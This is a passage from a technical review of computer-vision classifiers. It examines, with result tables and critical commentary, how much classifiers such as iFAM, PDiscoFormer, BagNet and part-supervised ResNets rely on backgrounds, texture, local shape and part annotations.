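A search for the worst background for each object found that, for 87.5 per cent of objects, at least one background made the network return the background's class. A single insect background made the network classify up to 52 per cent of the non-insect objects as insects. These are worst-case results for deliberately chosen backgrounds, so they don't measure how often the network fails in ordinary use.

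Training on Mixed-Rand pictures, whose backgrounds are unrelated to the label, raised accuracy by 17.3 points on random backgrounds and by 22.3 points on Mixed-Next, but lowered it on unedited pictures. The network was a plain global one, so different training pictures can reduce background dependence a good deal without a change in architecture.

Accuracy on random backgrounds has risen since those networks were trained. Aniraj and colleagues list a ResNet-50 with a more recent training recipe at 84.6 per cent on Mixed-Rand, compared with 76.3 in 2020. A ResNet-152 trained the same way has a gap of 4.7 points. More pre-training does not necessarily narrow the gap further. DINOv2, a vision transformer pre-trained on a very large collection of unlabelled photographs, has a gap of 6.0 points in its base size and 5.3 in its large size.

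### The same birds on foreign backgrounds

The best evidence on parts comes from the iFAM paper, which introduced Aniraj and colleagues' two-stage model with early masking. The paper compares it with global and part-based models on the base-size DINOv2 backbone, all trained on ordinary CUB photographs. "Frozen" means that training adjusted the layers on top of the backbone but left the backbone itself unchanged or nearly so, and "fine-tuned" means that training adjusted both. The rows with human outlines come from an earlier paper by the same four researchers, *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (2023), which used masks based on outlines that people drew.

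| Model | CUB (%) | Waterbird200 (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global, fine-tuned | 91.6 | 68.4 | 23.2 |
| Global, frozen | 89.2 | 76.6 | 12.6 |
| PDiscoFormer, 4 parts | 89.1 | 76.0 | 13.1 |
| Human outlines applied late, frozen | 88.6 | 76.6 | 12.0 |
| Human outlines applied late, fine-tuned | 90.7 | 74.8 | 15.9 |
| iFAM, 4 parts | 90.1 | 86.1 | 4.0 |
| Human outlines applied early, frozen | 90.1 | 86.9 | 3.2 |
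| Human outlines applied early, fine-tuned | 91.4 | 88.8 | 2.6 |

On foreign backgrounds, PDiscoFormer is level with the frozen global model, although it beats the fine-tuned one by 7.6 points. The frozen model is the fair comparison because PDiscoFormer's training also leaves almost all of the backbone frozen. With nearly 6,000 test pictures, the standard error of each figure is about half a point. Using more parts didn't help either, as PDiscoFormer scored 76.8 per cent with eight parts and 75.8 with sixteen.

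The late-masking rows make it unlikely that misplaced learned parts are the main explanation. With a frozen backbone, masks based on human outlines gave 76.6 per cent accuracy, the same as no mask. With a fine-tuned backbone, they raised accuracy by 6.4 points, but that only brought it back to roughly the frozen backbone's level.

Applying the outlines before the network mixes information across the image raised accuracy by 10.3 points with a frozen backbone and 14.0 points with a fine-tuned one. This fits the previous section's account of late masking.

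Fine-tuning also lowered the global model's accuracy on foreign backgrounds by 8.2 points but raised the early-masked model's by 1.9. A likely reason is that fine-tuning strengthens a model's use of whatever predicts the label, and with the background removed, the early-masked model has mostly the bird to use.

iFAM comes within three points of the best early-masked model although nobody gave it outlines. Its discovered regions are far from perfect. On Waterbird200, the overlap between the kept region and the true bird (their shared area divided by their combined area) averaged 63.7 per cent with four parts and 70.2 with sixteen, and accuracy was almost the same for both. Some loose background around the bird evidently does limited harm.

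PDiscoFormer is the only part-based model in the comparison, so these figures don't show how ProtoPNet and similar models would perform with the same backbone on the same bird data. Aniraj and colleagues both designed iFAM and tested it. They took the baselines from other papers or public models where they could and trained the rest themselves. The effect is probably too large to be an accident, but an independent replication would be more useful than another benchmark from the method's designers.

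### Which ingredients of iFAM matter

If early masking accounts for most of iFAM's robustness to background changes, the model may not need parts at all. Aniraj and colleagues changed one component at a time in the four-part model.

| Version | CUB (%) | Waterbird200 (%) | MetaShift, average (%) | MetaShift, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full iFAM | 90.1 | 86.1 | 88.7 | 88.6 |
| No second stage (PDiscoFormer) | 89.1 | 76.0 | 83.2 | 75.5 |
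| Masks left soft (not rounded) | 90.6 | 85.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 |
| One region, no part-shaping terms | 90.3 | 80.2 | 85.4 | 79.1 |
| No class labels for the selector | 88.9 | 85.0 | 86.9 | 82.3 |
| Second network frozen | 89.1 | 83.7 | 85.0 | 85.0 |

Removing the second stage lowers accuracy the most. Even when frozen, the masked second network scores 7.7 points higher than PDiscoFormer on foreign backgrounds, so iFAM's advantage doesn't come only from extra fine-tuning.

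With one region and no shaping terms, the selector chooses what to keep guided by little more than classification accuracy, and accuracy on foreign backgrounds falls to 80.2 per cent. Adding the shaping terms, which favour compact, consistent regions, raises it to 84.2 per cent, and dividing the bird into four parts raises it further to 86.1 per cent. On ordinary CUB pictures, the one-region selector is slightly more accurate without the shaping terms than with them (90.3 against 89.0 per cent), as one would expect if it sometimes keeps a piece of background that predicts the species.

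In this model, then, parts mainly help to find the bird.

The paper describes soft masks as significantly worse on unfamiliar backgrounds, but the Waterbird200 results don't support this, since the difference of 0.4 points is within sampling error. The difference on MetaShift is 2.3 points, but small differences on that benchmark are not very reliable. During training, iFAM randomly leaves out some parts so that the second network doesn't come to depend on any one of them. With dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, worst-group accuracy on MetaShift was 86.0, 82.0, 88.6 and 84.3 per cent. These results follow no sensible pattern, which suggests that a few points either way can be luck. The published setting is 0.3, the best of the four on this same benchmark. On Waterbird200 the dropout rate changes the result by less than a point, so the main finding doesn't depend on that choice.

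### Cats, dogs, ImageNet and chest X-rays

The number of parts matters much more on MetaShift than on birds. With four parts, iFAM's worst-group accuracy was 88.6 per cent, compared with 81.0 for the baseline that Aniraj and colleagues cite. With eight parts it was 78.8, because one of the extra parts captured indoor scenery. A user without labelled pictures of indoor dogs would have trouble choosing the number of parts.

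On Waterbirds, iFAM reached a worst-group accuracy of 97.0 per cent, against 94.0 for the cited baseline. Global models are already strong on this dataset. Fine-tuning DINOv2 alone beat all the earlier specialised methods for reducing background dependence on Waterbirds and MetaShift, while a transformer of the same size with ordinary ImageNet pre-training did not. Comparing a new part-based model on a recent backbone with an old global model on ResNet-50 therefore gives very little evidence about the effect of using parts.

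For ImageNet-9, Aniraj and colleagues used a single foreground region, so the test is really one of separating object from background.

| Model | Original (%) | Mixed-Same (%) | Mixed-Rand (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, global | 98.1 | 93.1 | 87.1 | 6.0 |
| PDiscoFormer, 1 region | 98.4 | 93.9 | 88.6 | 5.3 |
| iFAM, 1 region | 97.5 | 93.5 | 91.1 | 2.4 |

Here the gap is smaller because iFAM is 4.0 points more accurate than the global model on random backgrounds, while the two are about equally accurate on Mixed-Same. The late-masked model is again close to the global one.

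The chest X-rays come from SIIM-ACR, a public dataset for detecting collapsed lungs. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drainage tube, and a network can learn to detect the tube instead. The measure is AUC, the chance that an X-ray with the condition gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing would give 50 per cent. RAD-DINO is a version of DINOv2 for medical scans.

| Model | Average AUC (%) | Worst-group AUC (%) |
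|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.9 | 45.5 |
| RAD-DINO, global, frozen | 90.6 | 40.6 |
| RAD-DINO, global, fine-tuned | 92.6 | 54.3 |
| PDiscoFormer, 8 parts | 92.6 | 46.7 |
| GEORGE (reweights the training pictures) | 92.0 | 63.4 |
| iFAM, 8 parts | 92.1 | 65.9 |
| Trained with human-drawn boxes | 92.4 | 72.0 |
| Trained with human-drawn outlines | 93.3 | 82.0 |

(Another table in the same paper gives PDiscoFormer 48.1 in the worst group. Either figure is close to guessing.)

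Every model has an average AUC above 90, but several are useless in the worst group. PDiscoFormer is somewhat better than the frozen global model and somewhat worse than the fine-tuned one, so parts again bring no clear benefit without early masking. iFAM is clearly better than both, but it leads GEORGE, which uses an ordinary global ResNet-50, by only 2.5 points. iFAM scores 16 points below the model trained with outlines because it has to find the relevant region from class labels. A tube is also a harder case than water, because it lies inside the chest, where the relevant region is too.

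### Masks without parts, and regions without masks

Early masking seems to matter more than parts, and *AIM* (Amending Inherent Interpretability via Self-Supervised Masking), a 2025 method, offers a test of whether masking helps in models without parts. It adds mask estimators, trained without outlines or part labels, at several stages of a convolutional backbone. The masks set cells of the feature grid to zero, and an extra training term limits the share of cells that stay active, for example to 25 per cent. Training usually starts with every cell active and gradually tightens the limit.

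The table gives accuracy without and with the masks, for the same setting in all three backbones.

| Backbone | Waterbirds 95%, worst group | Waterbirds 100%, worst group | TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 81.6 → 92.7 | 39.6 → 74.0 | 59.5 → 77.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 71.1 → 76.0 | 41.3 → 52.2 | 50.2 → 65.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.6 → 82.4 | 36.5 → 38.1 | 19.5 → 44.0 |

The gains on TravelingBirds are large for every backbone. On the harsher Waterbirds, where bird and background always match in training, the gains depend heavily on the network. ConvNeXt gains 34 points, ResNet-101 gains fewer than two, and the ResNet-50 result varies by about nine points between runs. This makes sense because when water predicts "waterbird" perfectly, a small patch of water satisfies the area limit as well as a small patch of bird. The limit forces the network to select a region, but something else,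 perhaps the features it started with, has to direct that selection towards the bird.

ConvNeXt's 11-point gain with *AIM* on the standard Waterbirds is good evidence that masking features, rather than the input, can help. *AIM* applies masks at several stages inside the network and trains the backbone along with them. The iFAM bird tests applied only one mask, a human outline, at the end, so their weak results don't rule out a benefit from masking features.

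Changes in the heat maps don't closely match changes in accuracy. For ConvNeXt, *AIM* measured the share of a heat map's total intensity that fell on the bird. In one setting with a 35 per cent limit, this share stayed at 57 per cent on the harsher version of Waterbirds while worst-group accuracy rose from 39.6 to 77.1 per cent. On the standard version, the share fell from 68 to 63 per cent while worst-group accuracy rose by nine points. A model can evidently become much less dependent on the background without a larger share of its heat map falling on the bird.

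Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, took nearly the opposite approach. Their model, SEG-MIL-CBM, first uses existing vision models to cut the picture into regions that match named concepts. A network then processes each region separately, so the bird's features cannot absorb information from the pond. For each region i and class y it computes a class score g(i,y) and an attention weight a(i,y), and the final score is

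S(y) = a(1,y)·g(1,y) + a(2,y)·g(2,y) + …,

where the weights for each class add up to 1.

Even when the regions are isolated, the background can still affect the decision. Suppose a landbird stands beside a pond. The bird's region scores 3 points higher for "landbird" than for "waterbird", and the pond's region scores 4 points higher for "waterbird" than for "landbird". With equal weights, the pond adds 2 points for "waterbird" and the bird adds 1.5 for "landbird", so the classifier answers "waterbird". It answers "landbird" only if the bird's region has more than 4/7 of the weight, or about 57 per cent. The method discards regions that cover too much of the picture, but a modest patch of pond can remain.

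On Waterbirds, SEG-MIL-CBM reached 72.0 per cent accuracy in the worst group, against 65.1 for the best of the other concept-based models. The result is weak outside that family, since the plain ResNet-50 in *AIM*, with the same type of backbone, scored 71.1, give or take 6 points between runs. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that methods which train directly for the worst group can do better, though those methods don't explain their predictions by region. They also tested the model on generated pictures of dogs in snow or jungle, with 90 per cent of each class on its usual background in training. It reached 87.4 per cent in the worst group on that test.

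Together with the iFAM results, this suggests that a model can ignore a background only if its object features contain no information about the background and its decision stage excludes background regions. PDiscoFormer fails the first condition, and SEG-MIL-CBM fails the second.

### Should a classifier ignore the background?

One may object that all these tests penalise networks for sensibly using the background as evidence, since a blurred speck over the sea is more likely to be a gull than a crow. The best support for this objection comes from Xiao and colleagues, who found that for about 35 per cent of their test pictures, the network was right on the original and wrong when the same object appeared on a random background. They conclude that the network needs the background to classify those pictures correctly.

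The 35 per cent figure probably overstates how much the network needs the original background. A random background removes helpful context and often adds misleading context, and the cutting and pasting also does some damage to the image. An image can therefore count towards the 35 per cent because of the new background or the rough edges, even if the network would have recognised the object on its own.

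In more recent results, context helped less, at least for these tasks. On ordinary CUB photographs, the fine-tuned global model scored 91.6 per cent, and the model that used early human outlines to discard the entire background scored 91.4, a difference within sampling error. On the full ImageNet, iFAM scored 84.3 per cent and the global DINOv2 84.6. The object is easy to see in most pictures in both data sets, so context may help far more when objects are small, blurred or half-hidden.

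How to weigh the cost against the benefit depends on how often backgrounds mislead. Four-part iFAM gives up 1.5 points on ordinary bird pictures relative to the fine-tuned global model and gains 17.7 on foreign backgrounds. If a fraction p of the pictures in use were like those in Waterbird200 and the rest like CUB, iFAM would be more accurate overall when

17.7p > 1.5(1 − p),

that is, when p exceeds about 8 per cent. With early human outlines the threshold is about 1 per cent. Real mismatches are usually milder than the ones in Waterbird200, which would raise both thresholds. Against the frozen global model there is nothing to trade, since iFAM is better on both sets.

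Average accuracy is not always the right measure. In chest X-rays, a drainage tube is excellent evidence that the patient has had a collapsed lung, but a patient with a tube has already been treated. The classifier is most useful for patients without one.

One objection to these tests is that pasted images are unnatural, so errors on them prove little. Results on ImageNet-9 partly support this objection. The global DINOv2 model loses 5.0 points of accuracy between the original images and Mixed-Same, where the background still fits the class, and another 6.0 when the background is random. Almost half of the total loss therefore comes from something other than a background of the wrong class. The same may be true of some of the global model's 23-point drop on Waterbird200, but that dataset has no equivalent of Mixed-Same to measure it.

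The complaint explains less about the differences between models, since all of them were tested on the same pasted birds. The early-masked model with human outlines lost only 2.6 points on these images, so the pasting can't have damaged the birds much. Early masking also helped on MetaShift and the X-rays, which contain no pasted objects, although on MetaShift the size of the gain depended on the number of parts.

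A designer can also let a model use context in a limited way. In iFAM, the water can help the selector locate a distant gull without counting as evidence of its species. Context-aware CompositionalNets, developed in 2020 to detect partly hidden objects, represent the object and its context separately, so a designer can limit how much the context counts. This matters most when the object is partly hidden, because the less of it is visible, the larger the share of the evidence that comes from its surroundings. A model that mixes object and context into a single score cannot limit that share.

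## Tests of reliance on texture, local shape and object outline

A classifier that ignores the water can still recognise a gull by its outline, the shape of its beak or the pattern of its feathers. These cues fail under different conditions. A classifier that relies on texture can mistake a leopard-print cushion for a leopard, and one that relies on outline can miss a bird half hidden by a post. Part-based models may have an advantage in using shape, because parts such as beaks and wheels have shapes of their own. Global pooling classifiers can also learn shapes, though researchers still disagree about how far they do.

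### Cats with elephant skin

The best-known test comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (a CNN is a convolutional neural network). They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures whose shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these combinations from 16 everyday categories, using only object and texture pictures that all four of their networks labelled correctly. Ten people saw each combination for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 category icons.

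The table counts only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| | Chose the shape (%) | Chose the texture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

For several years many researchers took this as proof that convolutional networks recognise objects by texture. Differences in pooling don't explain how strong a network's preference for texture is. AlexNet and VGG-16, which have the weakest and strongest preferences, both end in fully connected layers, while GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, which fall between them, end in global average pooling.

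Geirhos and colleagues traced the preference for texture to the training pictures. They created a dataset called Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. They then trained a ResNet-50 on it. Its share of shape answers was 81 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the same architecture trained on ordinary photographs. Training on both sets together also lowered a standard measure of error from 76.7 to 69.3 on pictures corrupted by noise, blur, frost and other effects.

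### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) made the main challenge to this account in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They raised three objections to how Geirhos and colleagues set up the test.

One objection is that the texture pictures also contain colours and small shapes. The "texture" of a bottle is a picture of many bottles side by side, so a network that labels it "bottle" may have recognised a small bottle. This objection seems right, at least for man-made objects.

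Burgert and colleagues also point out that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. This matters for an averaging classifier, in which many weak cells can outweigh a few strong ones. The network trained on repainted photographs mostly classified the same pictures by shape, so the imbalance doesn't force a texture answer. But texture was useless in that network's training data, so the imbalance could still affect an ordinary network.

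The last objection concerns the people, who answered by clicking on icons that resembled silhouettes. The icons may have nudged them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues argue that making a network choose between two conflicting cues measures which one it prefers, and that this can differ from how much it depends on each cue in ordinary pictures. So they weakened one cue at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. They weakened texture with a smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the squares, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from 16 categories, and this time the people chose from an alphabetical list of names.

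The figures below give accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. The two ResNet-50 models have the same architecture but different training recipes. CLIP is a transformer trained on pictures paired with captions.

| | Texture weakened | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 97 | 76 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80 | 83 | 28 | 92 |
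| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 94 | 62 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 93 | 95 | 65 | 97 |
| EfficientNet | 89 | 87 | 24 | 99 |
| CLIP | 95 | 96 | 76 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no built-in texture bias and depend mostly on local shape. They also conclude that modern training can reduce this dependence, which the two ResNet-50 rows support. EfficientNet shows that a newer network doesn't necessarily depend less on local shape.

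The comparison between texture and local shape is weak because the two treatments differ in strength. By the paper's measures, a typical setting of the smoothing filter left about 52 per cent of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18 per cent of the shape. Some of the difference between 80 and 28 per cent must come from this mismatch. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their treatments reduce cues without eliminating them and that shuffling creates artificial block edges. They add that some pre-trained networks may have been trained on similarly edited images, which could explain part of the modern ResNet-50's advantage.

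The scoring rule also affects the comparison with people. A network's answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5. When Burgert and colleagues instead took the highest-scoring category as the answer, ConvNeXtV2 kept 75 per cent of its accuracy under local shuffling, almost the same as people. The standard ResNet-50 kept 36 per cent, still far less than people.

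Texture matters more when the classes are more finely divided. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a standard ResNet-50 kept on average 62 per cent of its accuracy when texture was weakened and 24 per cent when local shape was disrupted. It depended more on local shape than on texture in 88 per cent of the classes. It depended unusually little on local shape for some classes, including zebras, spider's webs and stone walls. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture, and several trained on medical images depended more on colour.

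The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both find that training can change which cues a network uses, even if its architecture stays the same. Both also suggest that an ordinary ResNet-50 relies on an object's overall outline much less than one might expect, since it kept 83 per cent of its accuracy after a 3 by 3 shuffle.

### BagNets, with local evidence and a global average

If small details are enough to recognise most photographs, a network that receives only those details should still do well. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced such a network, called BagNet. It falls between part-based and global pooling classifiers because it scores each small patch separately, as a part detector might, and then averages the scores over the whole picture.

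BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3 by 3 filters replaced by 1 by 1 filters. Unlike a 3 by 3 filter, a 1 by 1 filter doesn't mix each position with its neighbours, so the change limits the growth of the receptive field. The three versions compute each feature vector from a square 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, in a picture 224 pixels wide. A linear layer gives every square a score for each of the 1,000 classes, and the picture's score for a class is the mean over all squares.

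An ordinary ResNet-50 also averages local class scores, but each score can depend on distant pixels. In a BagNet, the score of a patch depends on that patch alone, so a heat map of the scores shows exactly where the evidence came from.

BagNet was surprisingly accurate. Brendel and Bethge measured its top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct label is among the five highest-scoring ones. With patches 17 pixels wide, each covering about 0.6 per cent of the image, BagNet reached 80.5 per cent, about as good as AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012. With patches 33 pixels wide, it reached 87.6 per cent. Geirhos and colleagues tested the same networks and got slightly different results on ImageNet. They also trained and tested the networks on the repainted photographs.

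| Network | Width of patch (pixels) | Top-5 accuracy, ImageNet (%) | Top-5 accuracy, Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no such limit | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BagNet-17 | 17 | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet-9 | 9 | 70.0 | 10.0 |

Using the smallest patches lowered accuracy by 23 points on ordinary photographs and by 69 points on repainted ones. Ordinary photographs therefore contain enough local evidence for a classifier to do fairly well without combining distant parts of an object, and training on them does little to make a network learn to combine those parts.

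Madala, Chandrasekaran and Bunk (2022), in *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches*, trained ordinary networks only on patches. Each patch got the label of the picture it came from, even a patch of plain sky in a picture of an aeroplane. At test time they averaged the scores of all the patches. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide, a ResNet-18 reached 66.7 per cent accuracy with patches of 4 by 4 pixels and 84.2 per cent with 8 by 8. This training rewards the use of background cues, because the network has to name the object even from patches that don't show it.

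A network can work from small patches, but this doesn't prove that ordinary networks do. In one of several tests for this, Brendel and Bethge scrambled pictures with a texture-synthesis algorithm that roughly preserves local features but destroys their arrangement. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, although people find many of these pictures hard to recognise. The algorithm doesn't work with ResNets or DenseNets, so the result covers only VGG-16.

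Another experiment tested whether networks just add up evidence from separate parts of an image. Brendel and Bethge divided each image into squares and blanked every second square in every second row, first one at a time and then all at once. In a BagNet, the loss from blanking them all equals the sum of the separate losses if the squares are far enough apart. VGG-16 came close to this for squares wider than about 30 pixels. Deeper networks deviated more from the sum, so they combine distant parts to some extent.

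Ordinary networks also depend on many of the patches that BagNets use. Brendel and Bethge blanked the 100 small squares that provided the most evidence in BagNet-33, covering 13 per cent of the picture. On average, the probability of the leading class dropped to 0.19 in VGG-16, 0.29 in ResNet-50 and 0.39 in ResNet-152. When they instead chose the squares using a saliency map computed from ResNet-50 itself, the probability in ResNet-50 fell only to 0.53.

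The shuffling results of Burgert and colleagues seem to conflict with this. If patches of 33 pixels are nearly enough, cutting a picture into squares of about 37 pixels and rearranging them should do little harm, yet the standard ResNet-50 lost 72 per cent of its accuracy. The ResNet-50 may depend on larger structures than a BagNet can use, but the cuts themselves may also do damage. Only about 2 per cent of 33-pixel windows fit inside one of the squares, so almost every patch that a BagNet-33 processed would contain a false edge. The shuffling test can't separate the effect of these edges from that of the lost arrangement.

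### Why readable evidence does not prevent shortcuts

BagNets make it easy to see which patches provide evidence for a class. For the tench, a large freshwater fish, the patches with the most evidence often show human fingers against a greenish background. Anglers often hold up their catch for photos, so fingers predict the label "tench" well. The fingers are a background cue small enough to fit in a patch 33 pixels wide.

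Limiting the receptive field ties each piece of evidence to a known image patch, but training on class labels still rewards using any patch that predicts the label. For a fish class, that can include the fingers of a person holding the fish as well as the fish's fins.

Other mistakes come from patches on an object. BagNets recognise book jackets mainly by their text and confuse them with printed T-shirts. They recognise flamingos by their beaks and confuse them with storks. A BagNet labelled a photograph of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because a piece of green cucumber had an edge like an apple's. VGG-16 also misclassified this photograph, although it isn't limited to small patches and could in principle have used context from the whole picture to get it right.

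BagNets don't necessarily depend more on backgrounds than other networks. In heat maps of ten randomly chosen test pictures, Brendel and Bethge saw most of the evidence on the objects and very little on background features such as the forest behind a deer. This is a small sample, and they didn't measure accuracy with replaced backgrounds.

A BagNet's restricted receptive field makes a shortcut easier to measure and perhaps to remove. Suppose "tench" scores 8 points, 3 of them from patches with fingers, and the next class scores 6, none of it from those patches. Without the finger patches, "tench" would score 5 and lose, which anyone can calculate from the heat map. The same calculation could mislead in an ordinary ResNet-50, because cells on the fish may carry information about the fingers. For the same reason, late masking should work much better in a BagNet, where only patches that straddle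 the outline mix fish and background. Somebody still has to supply the mask, because the BagNet's decision stage averages all the patches.

BagNet-33 is more transparent than ResNet-50, but its top-5 accuracy on ImageNet is about five to six points lower, and it processes about 155 images a second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50.

### Training on human part annotations

Human annotations can mark where the fish ends and the fingers begin, which class labels don't. In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022) used pictures on which people had outlined parts such as heads, feet and wheels. In their model, a segmenter built on a ResNet-50 assigns each pixel to a part or to the background, and a very small classifier then classifies the object from the resulting masks alone.

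In one version the classifier receives five numbers for each part: a confidence score, the two coordinates of its centre, and its spread in height and width. It gets no separate mask for the background. Training minimises a weighted sum of two errors,

L = (1 − c)·L(class) + c·L(parts),

where c sets the importance of the part outlines. The whole model has 26.7 million parameters, against 25.6 million for the plain ResNet-50 that served as the baseline.

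Sitawarin and colleagues hoped that using parts would make the network rely more on shape and be harder to fool. Their main test was an adversarial attack, which changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels in a pattern calculated to cause an error. They trained both models on attacked pictures and chose versions of the part model whose accuracy on unaltered pictures was similar to or higher than the baseline's.

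| Data set | ResNet-50, ordinary (%) | ResNet-50, attacked (%) | Part model, ordinary (%) | Part model, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PartImageNet | 90.6 | 7.7 | 90.8 | 24.1 |
| Cityscapes (people or vehicles) | 96.7 | 52.5 | 97.1 | 63.0 |
| PASCAL-Part (five classes) | 80.2 | 12.6 | 88.5 | 29.5 |

They also report that their part models rely less on texture than the ResNet-50 and are more robust to image corruption and background changes. However, the ResNet-50 was trained with only class labels, while the part models had a different structure and were also trained with outlines of every part, so these comparisons don't show which of the two differences helped.

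The successful attacks mostly left the outlines of the parts intact and changed the class that the segmenter assigned to them, so the segmenter seems to do much of the classifying. Because it processes the whole image, a misleading background, such as a pond, could still change the label by causing the segmenter to assign the parts to the wrong animal.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, come closer to separating the effect of labels from that of structure. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours outlining parts. Their work, combined with some older annotations, provided 100 annotated pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Li and colleagues trained a segmentation model on these pictures and used it to generate part masks for the rest of the training set. They then trained a ResNet-50, called MPM, to classify pictures while also predicting the part masks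 from three of its internal grids (28 by 28, 14 by 14 and 7 by 7).

After training, MPM drops the layers that predict parts and becomes an ordinary ResNet-50. It therefore has the benefit of part labels but no part stage when it classifies a picture. The next table compares it with other versions on ImageNet, all trained on attacked pictures. Here the attack changes each pixel by at most 4 levels, or 8 in the last column.

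| Version | Ordinary (%) | Attacked (%) | Attacked, double strength (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No part labels | 67.1 | 38.1 | 12.6 |
| Two-stage, classifies from part masks | 67.3 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| MPM | 67.8 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| MPM, part labels on the 7 by 7 grid only | 67.3 | 36.9 | 8.8 |
| MPM, human-drawn masks only | 65.5 | 33.0 | 9.4 |

MPM does at least as well as the two-stage model, which follows the design of Sitawarin and colleagues and has more than twice as many parameters, so a classifier can keep whatever part labels add here without a part stage. But the differences between the top three rows are small. Li and colleagues measured accuracy under attack on 10,000 pictures, which gives each figure near 39 per cent a standard error of about half a percentage point.

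Extra labels don't always help either. A network given part labels only on its last grid was easier to fool than one given none. Using only the human-drawn masks, which cover less than a tenth of the training pictures, lowered accuracy on every test. Li and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted to the annotated pictures.

They also replaced the part masks with outlines of whole objects. Under the standard attack, accuracy was 37.3 per cent with object outlines, 39.1 with part masks and 38.1 with neither. Under an attack not used in training, which limits the overall size of the change to the image instead of the change to each pixel, the figures were 23.6, 24.3 and 21.6. They take these results as evidence that detailed part annotations help. But under the second attack, object outlines alone gave 2.0 of the 2.7 points gained with part masks, so most of that benefit may come from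 learning where the object is.

Part labels made little difference to results on the tests of texture and shape. Without adversarial training, they raised accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet from 6.9 to 7.4 per cent and left accuracy on sketches almost unchanged, at 25.7 per cent with part labels and 25.8 without. Adversarial training without part labels raised accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet to 12.5 per cent. Part labels helped more consistently on corrupted images. In adversarially trained networks, they improved accuracy on all 15 types of corruption, raising the average from 34.9 to 36.4 per cent.

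These gains are far smaller than those Sitawarin and colleagues reported. One possible reason is that Sitawarin and colleagues used small data sets with few classes, so outlines add more to what a network can learn from the class labels. The baselines also differ, since Li and colleagues improved the training recipe of their plain ResNet-50 before making any comparisons.

Nobody has yet separated the effect of part labels from that of model structure in this way for background errors. Li and colleagues did not test replaced backgrounds. Part annotations probably help, because they mark every pixel outside the object as background. PDiscoFormer is roughly the opposite case, with a part stage but no part labels, and it did no better than the frozen global model on foreign backgrounds. The most direct test would be to train a plain ResNet-50 and a two-stage model on the same part masks and compare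 them on ImageNet-9 or Waterbirds.

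## Where learned prototypes fall on the image

In a photo of a bird on water, a prototype trained only on class labels can match the bird, the water or parts of both. Researchers check this after training by comparing the region a prototype matches with hand-drawn outlines. In a 2025 comparison of three prototype models, the prototypes for birds often covered both bird and background, and few covered only a single body part.

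### From a prototype to a region of the picture

ProtoPNet draws its rectangles from an enlarged similarity map, on the assumption that each cell describes the pixels directly beneath it. Prototypical relevance propagation (PRP) instead traces the highest similarity score back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the inputs that produced it, until every pixel has a share.

The enlarged map and PRP can disagree about where a prototype falls. Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) applied both methods to ProtoPNet in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*. For the red-breasted merganser, a diving duck, the enlarged map marked the back of the head and PRP marked the beak. Any location score therefore depends partly on the method used to draw the region.

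Schlinge and colleagues, who ran the 2025 comparison, used PRP, kept the top 5 per cent of pixels, and computed two scores:

object overlap = highlighted pixels on the bird / all pixels of the bird

background overlap = highlighted pixels off the bird / all highlighted pixels

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 2,509 highlighted pixels. Suppose a gull covers 12,288 pixels, or 12 cells of the grid, and 1,500 of the highlighted pixels fall on it. The object overlap, which is the share of the gull that is highlighted, is then 12 per cent. The background overlap, which is the share of highlighted pixels that fall outside the gull, is 40 per cent. If the highlighted pixels were scattered at random, these figures would be about 5 and 76 per cent.

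Highlighting a fixed 5 per cent of the image makes object overlap hard to interpret. In this picture, overlap could not exceed 20 per cent even if every highlighted pixel were on the gull. Schlinge and colleagues found that prototypes covered about a tenth of the object on average, and took this as a sign that the prototypes focus on individual parts. But a tenth is only twice the chance level, and the cut-off rules out high values whether or not prototypes focus on parts.

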